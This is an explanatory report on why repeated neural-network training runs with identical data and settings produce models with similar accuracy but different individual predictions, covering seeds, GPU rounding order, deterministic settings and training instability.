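# Run-to-run variance in neural-network training: why accuracy and AUC can hide changed individual predictions

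## What a training run is and where randomness enters it

Run-to-run variance in neural networks is the difference between models from repeated training on the same data with the same settings. The models usually perform about equally well overall, but they disagree about individual cases.

Suppose a hospital trains a network on Monday to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, trains it again on Tuesday, and tests both models on ten X-rays with known diagnoses. Monday's model gets cases 3 and 7 wrong, and Tuesday's gets cases 5 and 9 wrong. Both are 80% accurate, but the answer for four of the ten patients depends on which model the hospital keeps. That share is the disagreement between the two runs, which many papers call churn.

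Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, give a more extreme example, in which two training runs of one language model are each right 60% of the time but give the same answer on only 20% of the items. If each item has two possible answers, this is the most that two models with 60% accuracy can disagree, because they never make the same mistake. The disagreement they measured was smaller and varied widely by task. Pairs of runs agreed on about 98% of items in a sentiment test and about 68% in a test of picking the likelier cause or effect of an event.

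### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and computes a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability. Training searches for weights that produce good scores on the training set, a collection of cases with known answers. The loss, a number that increases as the scores get further from the known answers, guides the search.

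The standard way to lower the loss is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that weight. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ the gradient at that point, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which controls how far each step goes. Computing $g_t$ from the whole training set would be slow, so each step uses a minibatch of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and the next step uses the next one. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

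In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained image classifiers on 50,000 small images for 500 epochs with minibatches of 512, which takes roughly 49,000 updates. Each update starts from the weights the previous one left, so a difference at any step carries into all later steps, and training tends to enlarge it.

A training run takes a network from its starting weights to a finished model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) uses "training configuration" to mean everything that goes into a run, including the data, the network design, and the optimisation method and its settings, except the seed, which is the number that fixes the run's random choices. A configuration defines a range of possible models, some more likely than others, and each run produces one of them. In *Measuring deep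 learning performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) repeated each of 186 experiments with 100 different seeds, 18,600 runs in all, to describe performance as a distribution rather than a single figure.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

Developers evaluate a finished model on a test set of cases not used in training. The model gives each case a score, and a decision threshold converts that score into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.51 means "pneumonia" and 0.49 means "no pneumonia", so a tiny shift near the threshold can change the answer, while a large shift far from it may not. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model answers correctly.

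AUC, short for "area under the curve", does without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Take two patients with pneumonia, who score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it, who score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. In three of them the sick patient has the higher score; only the pairing of 0.4 with 0.6 comes out the wrong way round. The AUC is therefore three quarters, or 0.75. An AUC of 1 means that every positive case outranks every negative one, and 0.5 is what random scores would give on average. (The same four scores, cut at 0.5, give an accuracy of only 50%, since the threshold puts the patients at 0.4 and 0.6 on the wrong sides.)

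AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores leaves it at 0.75, although a patient's predicted risk of 90% becomes 45%. A model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 80% of the cases that score about 0.8 are positive. Accuracy and AUC are aggregate metrics, meaning that each summarises a whole test set in a single number. Neither shows whether another run would have given a particular patient the same score.

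### The places where chance enters

Random choices in a computer program usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from one starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so reusing a seed can, in principle, replay every random choice that depends on it. In neural-network training, the generator typically determines the starting weights, the contents of each minibatch, and which units a technique called dropout switches off (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*).

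The first source of randomness is the initial weights. If all the weights in a layer started equal, they would receive equal updates and stay equal. Programmers therefore draw the starting values at random, commonly from a bell curve centered on zero whose width depends on how many inputs the layer has. A seed fully determines this draw.

Data order is random because the program shuffles the training set, either once or before every epoch, and then splits it into minibatches. Two runs with different shuffles train on the same cases but group them differently at every step. A seed controls the shuffle too, as long as the data-loading code uses it.

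Augmentation randomly alters training cases, for example by mirroring or cropping a picture, to get more use out of a limited collection. A seed controls these alterations. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) went further than setting a seed in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They stored the shuffled, altered pictures for every epoch in advance, so that each run received the same pictures in the same order.

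Dropout sets a new random selection of the network's internal outputs to zero each time during training. This discourages the network from fitting quirks of the training set. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) likens the effect to training many differently built networks in parallel. The seed also determines which outputs are set to zero.

Low-level arithmetic is the one source of randomness that a seed doesn't control. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split a calculation into parallel pieces whose order can vary, and the rounding varies with the order. Summers and Dinneen tested cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network operations, and in one test found that a single operation's output differed by 0.003%. Users can only switch off the varying behaviour, where the library allows it, and doing so made cuDNN about 15% slower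 in Summers and Dinneen's tests.

Following earlier work, Coakley and Gundersen sort these sources into two families. Algorithmic randomness comes from initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout, which people include in training on purpose because they help. Implementation nondeterminism comes from differences in hardware and software libraries and is an unwanted side effect of fast computation. According to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), setting the seeds for the algorithmic sources makes the outcome exactly the same if everything else stays the same.

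PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for one of the main programming libraries in the field, warns that identical seeds may give different results on different releases, on different platforms, or on an ordinary processor (CPU) and a GPU. There is also more than one seed to set, because PyTorch, the Python language and the numerical library NumPy each have their own random number generator. A program that loads data through several parallel processes has to seed those as well.

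Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated training runs with identical initial weights, data order and augmentation. On a CPU, the runs agreed on every test picture, but on a GPU the disagreement was 3.7%. *LODESTAR* (2026) trains a small component that helps a language model choose between answers. Repeating the training with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three different seeds. With only one rerun and three seeds, the ratio is rough, but the same-seed difference is not zero.

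Even when a fixed seed makes a training run repeatable, it reproduces only one of the possible models, so repeating the run does not show whether another seed would have produced a better or worse one. In a review of 85 language-processing papers, Bethard found 24 that used a single fixed seed. Authors often justify this practice as a way to make results replicable, but Bethard classes it as risky.

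### Retraining, new data and sampled answers

This report is about the variation that comes from retraining on the same data, which is easy to confuse with two other kinds. One comes from changing the training data. If the hospital had collected X-rays from a different thousand patients, it would have obtained a different model, even with every random choice held fixed. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes a "multiverse" of models that other samples of the same size would have produced. One person's estimated risk may vary greatly across these models, especially when the samples are small.

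In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the effect of changing the training data with the effects of seeded sources of randomness, such as initial weights and data order, on five tasks. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, and simulated new data by randomly redrawing the training set from the existing cases. Redrawing the data changed measured performance most. Initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, and data order for about as much as initial weights. Retraining on the same data therefore had a smaller effect on aggregate metrics in these experiments, but that effect remains when the data cannot change.

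Retraining can change how the program arranges the training cases, but not which cases are in the training set. *LODESTAR* calls its seed a "training-data seed", but the seed only regroups and reorders the same 1,939 questions, so its effect counts as retraining. Cross-validation, which is common in medical research, trains several models on different portions of the data and tests each on the portion left out. The spread between those models therefore mixes the effect of retraining with the effect of different data.

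The other source of confusion is the sampling of answers from a finished model. A chatbot normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same question differently even when its weights are frozen. This randomness has its own seed, usually called a sampling or decoding seed. *Trajectory as the Teacher* (2026), a study of text generators, reports averages over five decoding seeds and notes that they bound the variation in a fixed model's output but do not cover independent training runs.

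*The FID Lottery* (2026) measured variation from both training and sampling in an image generator, training it with 25 seeds and drawing images from each finished model with 10 sampling seeds. It scored the images with FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group. FID varied 3.2 times as much across training seeds as across sampling seeds. Drawing ten times as many images from one model reduces the variation from sampling but not the variation from training.

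With language models, researchers can remove the sampling by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen, evaluated one finished model three times with greedy decoding, on different GPUs, and the model got 278 of 510 items right each time. Scores from three training runs with different seeds were spread over 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test. The gaps were much larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), which also used greedy decoding. Three training runs of one Greek-language reasoning model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

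### When training starts from a finished model

Much current work uses fine-tuning, which takes a pretrained model, already trained on a large general collection of text or images, and continues training it on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Every fine-tuning run can start from the same pretrained weights, which removes most of the randomness from initialization and often leaves data order as the main random choice.

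In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) fine-tuned an image network 50 times to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same division of 112,120 X-rays into training, tuning and test portions. By their account, only the order of the training cases differed between runs, so the differences they found between the 50 models came from shuffling.

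Even when a run starts from an already trained model, however, some of the starting weights are usually random. A general language model has no output for "these two sentences mean the same", so whoever fine-tunes it for that task adds a small final layer, which starts with random weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) studied a model in which this layer held 2,048 of 340 million weights, about 0.0006%. They gave the layer and the data order separate seeds and trained every combination, using 25 seeds for each on three tasks and 15 for each on a fourth. The two sources contributed almost equally to the spread in performance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, known as adapters. Their seed set the adapters' starting values and the data order, and varying those two was enough to produce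 the 7.7-point gap.

Starting every run from the same pretrained model also hides the variation that pretraining introduces, since that model came from a single run. *GSLM2* (2026) examined a speech system trained in two stages, first an encoder that turns sound into units and then a language model over those units. Repeating only the second stage eight times with one seed still produced some variation, but retraining the encoder accounted for an estimated 67% to 98% of the total variance, depending on the measure.

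Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the same effect with 278 small language models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. All the models learned facts about the positions of 5,175 cities, and their losses at the end of pretraining were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to answer a new kind of question, about angles between cities. On pairings of regions left out of the fine-tuning data, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When seven of the models were each fine-tuned with 14 data orders, only those near the border between success and failure varied much in accuracy. Someone who downloaded one of the 278 models and fine-tuned it repeatedly would therefore have seen little of the full range. These were miniature models in an artificial world, however, and the gap appeared on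 questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Most of the models did well on familiar questions.

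## Why the same code and seed can give different numbers on a GPU

Suppose the hospital fixes every seed before its Monday and Tuesday runs. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same X-rays in the same order, but on a GPU they can still produce different models. The GPU's rounding depends on the order in which it adds numbers, and the seeds don't control that order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

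Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation, with a limited number of digits and an exponent that places the point. The 32-bit version has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so it can store every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) exactly. Above that, it skips some whole numbers. Around 100 million it can store only every eighth one, and the computer rounds any result in between to the nearest number it can store.

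Add 1 to 100,000,000 in this format and the answer is 100,000,000, because 100,000,001 falls in a gap. Take 100,000,000 away again and nothing is left. If the two large numbers cancel first, the 1 survives:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

The order of addition can change the result even when the numbers are small. Warden's *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* gives the example of adding two copies of 0.00000005 to 1. Adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1 gives 1.00000012. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small on its own to change the total.

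Neural networks consist largely of such sums. Each output of a layer is a sum of many products of weights and inputs, and each gradient is a sum of contributions from all the cases in a minibatch. A training run may involve trillions of operations, so changing their order is almost certain to change some of the results. Warden notes that 64-bit numbers would make the differences rarer but would not eliminate them, and would slow training considerably.

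### Why the order changes

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of cores, and the time each core takes depends on conditions such as what is already in its nearby memory. The program can wait for all the partial sums and combine them in a fixed order, or it can let each core add its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The second method is faster and uses atomic additions, which stop two cores from overwriting each other but do not fix the order in which they add.

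In language models, this problem arises in attention, the operation that relates each word to the others in a text. *DASH* (2026) traces the variation to the gradient calculation, where the fast default code uses atomic additions. Three of the four attention implementations PyTorch lists give repeatable scores but, by default, unrepeatable gradients. A finished model can therefore return the same scores every time on one machine even if its training can't be repeated.

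Choosing algorithms by speed can also make runs differ. The cuDNN library has several algorithms for convolution, the sliding-window calculation in most image networks. An optional feature times them the first time a program needs a convolution and keeps the fastest. Because the timings fluctuate, the next run may use a different algorithm, which adds numbers in a different order. Parallel data loading can change the order of the training examples themselves, even with the same seed, if several processes prepare the images and pass them on as they finish.

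NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Library*, the manual for the company's matrix routines, guarantees bit-for-bit identical results across runs that use the same library version, GPU architecture and number of core clusters. The guarantee does not hold when a program runs several streams of work on the GPU at once, because the library may then use different implementations.

Large models add another source of variation because many GPUs share each sum. Each GPU adds up its own portion, and a communication library combines the results in an order that depends on the number of GPUs, the size of the message and the layout of the network. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared runs of a language model with 8 billion weights on two GPUs and on four. Repeating the two-GPU run gave the same result bit for bit. Moving to four GPUs changed some of the model's next-word predictions before any training,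 and the training losses then diverged. With a 4-bit number format, which reduces the computing resources needed for training, 18 times as many predictions changed as with a 16-bit one.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) details further reasons why results differ between kinds of chip. To compute $a \times b + c$, a chip may round once at the end or round after both the multiplication and the addition, and compilers choose differently for different hardware. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own random number generator.

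A GPU can also use a different number format from the one the programmer asked for. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), modern NVIDIA GPUs typically do "32-bit" matrix multiplications on special circuits that first round the inputs to about 10 binary digits, unless the programmer turns this off.

### What happens when only the arithmetic varies

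In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) measured how much this affects accuracy. On the same type of GPU, they trained six image classifiers 16 times each with nothing fixed and 16 times each with every seed fixed. They repeated this with 11 combinations of library versions. The table gives the largest accuracy gap they found for each network between the best and worst of 16 runs.

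| Network | Weights | Gap with nothing fixed (points of accuracy) | Gap with all seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds helped the small LeNet networks, where unlucky starting weights could ruin a run. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs never reached 20% accuracy. Fixing the seeds had no visible effect on the three larger networks. These are worst cases, but they are not outliers. For WideResNet, the gap averaged more than 2 points across the 11 library combinations and never fell below 1.6.

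Gaps of this size can reverse a comparison. With seeds fixed, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, so ResNet56 is the better network on this task. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4%, and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%. A researcher who trained each network once could have gotten those two runs and concluded that ResNet38 was better. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners and found that 63.4% did not know that software and hardware alone could make runs differ, and another 20.4% were unsure.

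Individual predictions vary much more between runs than accuracy does. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured the effects of seeds and arithmetic separately on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one set of models with different seeds and deterministic arithmetic, and another with fixed seeds and nondeterministic arithmetic. Average accuracy was 76.61% in the first set and 76.60% in the second, but pairs of models disagreed on 14.89% of the test images in the first set and 14.68% in the second.

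When both sources varied, disagreement was about the same as with either alone, or slightly higher, and well below the nearly 30% that adding the two effects would give. This suggests that training amplifies a disturbance to roughly the same extent whatever its origin. Controlling only one of the two sources therefore reduces disagreement very little.

The same overlap makes an earlier estimate unreliable. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compared 50 runs of a network that shared one seed with 50 runs that used different seeds. The standard deviations of accuracy and loss in the same-seed runs were 74% to 87% of those in the different-seed runs. The paper concluded that GPU arithmetic causes about 80% of the spread, much more than all other sources. But standard deviations of independent sources don't add the way their variances do. If the sources were independent, GPU arithmetic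 would account for 55% to 76% of the variance. Because they overlap, even that range is not a true share.

Zhuang and colleagues also isolated the effect of rounding, using Google's TPUs. These chips perform operations in a fixed order, so with all seeds fixed, accuracy did not vary between repeated runs. The team then trained ten small networks that differed only in the order of the data. In one test, a single minibatch held all 50,000 training pictures, so every step added up the same 50,000 contributions and the order would not matter in exact arithmetic. The finished models still disagreed on some test pictures, because the chips had added the contributions in different orders, which changed the rounding.

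In the same-seed GPU runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the weights diverged within 100 steps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports 1,000 runs that each trained a small network for ten epochs, and no two ended with the same weights.

Differences between machines can also come from software bugs rather than rounding. Pietrowski and Gajda (2021), in *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, reported that one network learned better on a GPU than on a CPU, and suggested that the noise in GPU arithmetic might help. They later retracted the paper. The effect appeared with the Chainer library but disappeared with PyTorch, so it was probably caused by a bug.

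### Small classes and small groups

Overall accuracy also does not show which classes changed. In the WideResNet runs with all seeds fixed, accuracy on one of the 100 classes, "camel", ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a gap of 52.4 points. The test set had 21 camels, so the worst run recognised 8 of them and the best 19. Pham and colleagues argue that a shortage of examples cannot explain the gap, because the other classes were about as small. But 21 pictures is still very few, so each one changes the class's accuracy by almost five points, and camel had the largest gap of the 100 classes. On a simpler task, with ten classes of roughly 250 test pictures each, the largest gap for any class was 12.2 points. The camel result is still a real effect, since the order of some additions changed how many camels the model recognised by 11, and that would matter to anyone using the model to detect them.

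The same pattern raises a question of fairness when the classes are groups of people. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks to recognise a yes-or-no attribute in celebrity photographs. Between runs, accuracy varied 3.3 times as much for older people as it did overall, and the rate at which the networks missed the attribute varied 4.6 times as much for men as it did overall. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 pictures showed men with the attribute, while 22,880 showed women with it. Both seeds and arithmetic varied in these runs, so the figures do not show how much the arithmetic contributed.

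In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) trained the same networks on four NVIDIA GPUs (T4, V100, A100 and L4), keeping everything else the same, including the seeds and data order. They then measured how much the loss for each group varied across GPUs. On a set of face photographs labelled by ethnicity, it varied by 0.034 for the largest group, "White", and by 0.122 for the smallest, "Others". When they removed four fifths of the ships from a balanced set of pictures, the variation in loss for ships rose from 0.017 to 0.046.

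Their explanation starts from a bound on the change in a group's loss:

$$\Delta \le \lVert g \rVert \, \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda \rho^2$$

This leaves out a term they found negligible. $\rho$ measures how far apart the weights from two chips are, $g$ is the gradient of the group's own loss at the finished weights, and $\lambda$ describes how sharply that loss curves. The same shift in the weights hurts a group more if its loss is steep or sharply curved.

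Small groups tend to have steeper losses. Training settles where the overall loss is flat, so the groups' gradients, weighted by size, cancel out. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, the smaller group's gradient must be nine times as large as the other's. A group's curvature depends on how many of its cases lie close to the border between two answers, and in the face data the smallest group was closest to it.

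Hardware enters the bound only through $\rho$, so a new seed that moved the weights equally far should also affect the smallest groups most. The fairness problem that Nelaturu and colleagues describe is therefore probably a problem of retraining in general, and changing the GPU is one way to expose it.

### What the deterministic settings do

Both of the main programming libraries let users force the arithmetic to repeat. In PyTorch, the `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms` setting replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones, or stops the program with an error if no deterministic version exists. Its reference page lists cumulative sums of floating-point numbers on a GPU among the operations affected.

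Turning off cuDNN's speed trials guarantees the same convolution algorithm in every run, but that algorithm may itself be nondeterministic, so users also need the main determinism switch. The switch has a milder mode that only prints a warning and lets attention keep using its nondeterministic code. Some matrix operations also need a separate setting outside the program to prevent nondeterminism from parallel streams.

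TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism* does something similar with one command, and also makes data-loading steps run in a fixed order. Here too, some operations stop with an error because no deterministic version exists. TensorFlow's developers say that bugs may cause other operations to vary without raising an error.

Deterministic settings make results repeatable only if the hardware and software stay the same. TensorFlow requires the same hardware, operating system and library versions in every run. NVIDIA's *Determinism in Deep Learning* lists the same number of GPUs, the same GPU architecture, and the same versions of the driver, CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform), cuDNN and the framework.

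Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues (2021) tested these conditions in *mlf-core* by training a small digit classifier five times under each of three set-ups: nothing fixed, seeds fixed, and seeds fixed with deterministic algorithms. Only the last gave identical losses on a CPU, on one GPU and on several GPUs. When they ran the deterministic version on three computers, the two with identical hardware gave exactly the same loss, and the third, with different hardware, gave a different one. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) likewise notes that models trained on an NVIDIA V100 and on an H100 can have similar accuracy but very different predictions.

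Heumos and colleagues also used a network to compress data on gene activity in blood cells, then sorted the cells into clusters, a common way of identifying cell types. Without deterministic algorithms, cluster sizes changed enough from run to run to give cells different labels.

Deterministic training is slower, but the slowdown varies widely. Zhuang and colleagues found that it took between 1.01 and 1.85 times the normal GPU time for ten well-known image networks on a V100. A test network with large convolutions took 7.46 times as long on the older P100, but 2.41 times as long on the V100 and 1.96 times on the T4. The often-quoted figure of 746% comes from the P100 result and is a ratio to normal time, not an increase. The small network that ran 1,000 times needed 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. Data loading can slow down even more. TensorFlow's documentation warns that a loading step with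 random alterations may become several orders of magnitude slower because it can no longer run in parallel.

Engineers have since reduced how much determinism slows the training of language models. *DASH* reorders the attention gradient so that cores spend less time waiting for their turn, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. The paper describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training system, as long as the arrangement of GPUs stays the same.

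### The same bits on different hardware

Programmers can get identical numbers on different chips either by forcing every chip to do the same operations in the same order or by making the additions exact, so that their order doesn't affect the result.

*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that takes the first route with its own versions of the common operations. The company Gensyn then used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. RepOps fixes the order of every sum and always rounds multiplication and addition separately. It also sets extremely small numbers to zero on all hardware, because Apple's chips do so anyway. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so every chip draws the same one. The data order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either. As a result, anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer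 and compare the result with the published one. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, relies on exact addition. It works with 4-bit numbers, whose products are small whole numbers multiplied by a power of two. If the absolute values of those whole numbers in a sum add up to less than $2^{24}$, every partial total fits into the 24 binary digits of precision in the 32-bit format, so nothing is rounded and any order gives the same answer. In one test, 99.2% of the matrix results met this condition. CertiSum checks the condition quickly, keeps the fast result if it holds and recomputes the rest exactly. Attention and most gradient calculations rarely pass, so CertiSum skips the check and uses slower, exact code for them.

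The team trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and on NVIDIA chips and got bit-identical results. On AMD chips, the method lengthened each training step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. That is far less overhead than OPEN-1B's approach, but 200 steps is a short run, and the method depends on the 4-bit format.

General tools are also starting to appear. NVIDIA now offers three levels of repeatability for sums on its GPUs: no guarantee, the same result every time on one GPU, and the same result on any of its GPUs. The strictest level takes 20% to 30% longer on large sums, and so far the choice exists only for sums. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the results of a GPU's matrix circuits exactly on an ordinary processor, so that someone checking a result would not need the original chip.

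### One draw, repeated exactly

Exact repetition helps with debugging, testing and auditing. If a long run fails at step 40,000, an engineer can replay that step to look for the fault without wondering whether timing caused the failure. After rewriting part of the code, a programmer can check that the results are still identical to the last bit. Without exact repetition, the test has to allow some tolerance and may miss a real mistake. Auditors benefit most, because a bit-for-bit replay would reveal any difference between the data used in training and the data declared. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few added training cases can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Checks that accept approximate agreement could miss it.

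Deterministic settings don't make a model's predictions less arbitrary. If the hospital turns them all on, Tuesday's model will match Monday's exactly, but the predictions for the four patients on whom the two models had disagreed will still depend on the choice of seed. The settings hide that disagreement without reducing it, and it can reappear when the hospital replaces its GPU or updates a library and has to retrain.

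Jordan used fully deterministic training, so repeated runs with the same seeds gave the same network. Even so, slightly changing a single starting weight altered about 7% of the predictions after short runs. Estimating that kind of variation takes several runs with different seeds. Deterministic arithmetic can help because it lets a researcher change one source of randomness at a time, as Zhuang and colleagues did. With a single seed, however, it can make a misleading result repeatable. If a laboratory's fixed settings happened to produce the worst ResNet56 run and the best ResNet38 run, it would rank the two networks incorrectly and get the same ranking each time it reran the code.

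## How training turns a tiny difference into a different model

In the ImageNet runs of Zhuang and colleagues, rounding differences alone produced almost as much disagreement as new seeds, even though a new seed replaces every starting weight and rounding changes a number only around its eighth digit. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training, which enlarges even the smallest difference until the two runs are about as far apart as any other two runs. They tested this by changing one thing at a time, in one case only the last binary digit of a single weight.

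### One source at a time

Summers and Dinneen controlled each source of randomness separately. To measure the effect of the initial weights, they trained 100 networks, each with a different seed for the weights but the same shuffles and augmentation, and ran cuDNN in deterministic mode. For data order, they kept the initial weights the same and changed the shuffling seed instead. For cuDNN, they fixed every seed, turned deterministic mode off and trained 100 times.

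The network was a ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier with an average accuracy of 90%. It classified small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and 10,000 test pictures. Disagreement is averaged over all pairs of the 100 models.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
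| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Data order and cuDNN | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Data order, augmentation and cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Initial weights do not stand out, though researchers blame them most often for run-to-run variance. Much of the spread in the middle column is probably noise, because each standard deviation is uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points and each row depends slightly on which seeds Summers and Dinneen held fixed.

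They also averaged the scores of two models at a time. Averaging two identical models would gain nothing, and the gain grows as the models differ more. Accuracy rose by 1.76 to 1.84 points whichever source had varied, so the models differed by about the same amount by this measure too.

With all four sources varying, the measured standard deviation is 0.26 points. If the sources contributed independently, their variances would add and the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points, so their effects are not additive.

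### One weight, one bit

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest possible amount, moving it to the next number that the 32-bit format can store, for example from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313. Everything else about the run stayed the same, including the arithmetic.

The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. The gap later narrowed, and the finished models scored 90.0% and 90.12%. Anyone who saw only those final scores would have concluded that the change had almost no effect.

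They then repeated this 100 times, choosing a different weight each time. On average, two of the resulting models disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures, or about 1,060 of the 10,000. The rate was nearly the same for two runs that shared only their configuration.

This explains why the rows of the table look alike. A different shuffle, a mirrored picture or a rounding difference each changes the weights by at least one bit early in training, so each causes at least as much variation as the one-bit change. But the one-bit change already causes nearly all the variation there is, because two runs that have completely diverged can't become more different.

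The pattern holds for other networks and tasks, with some exceptions. The next table compares disagreement after a one-bit change with disagreement when all sources varied.

| Network and task | All sources | One bit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
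| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small language model, newspaper text | 17.4% | 17.7% |

The language model predicts each next word in a text, and disagreement is the share of positions where two models predict different words. Changing only the initial weights produced 17.3% disagreement, as did changing only the randomness in dropout and similar operations. The two ImageNet figures are also almost the same, though that comparison uses 20 runs per row instead of 100.

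A one-bit change produced only about half the usual disagreement for the digit classifier and for the convolutional network with one hidden layer. The digit classifier was right 99.14% of the time, so few of its predictions could differ between runs. Summers and Dinneen suggest that instability depends on the network, the data and how closely the network fits its training set.

The one-bit change affected every model except the linear one, which has no hidden layer. None of the linear model's test predictions changed in any of the 100 runs. Its runs still disagreed on 5.5% of pictures when all sources of randomness varied, because different shuffles and augmentation made its training slightly different, but training did not enlarge small differences.

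### Why nearby runs move apart

The curvature of the loss explains why the linear model behaves differently. Take two runs with the same minibatches and the same learning rate $\eta$, and write $\delta_t$ for the small gap between their weights after $t$ steps. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

The Hessian $H_t$ measures how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. In a direction where the curvature is $h$, each step multiplies the gap by $1 - \eta h$.

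With a learning rate of 0.1, each step in a valley with curvature 2 multiplies the gap between two runs by 0.8, so they come together. On a ridge with curvature -2, the factor is 1.2, and they move apart. They also move apart in a very steep valley. With curvature 25, the factor is -1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side.

For a linear model with the standard classification loss, the loss surface is a single bowl with no ridges, so a gap between two runs cannot grow if the learning rate is small enough to prevent overshooting.

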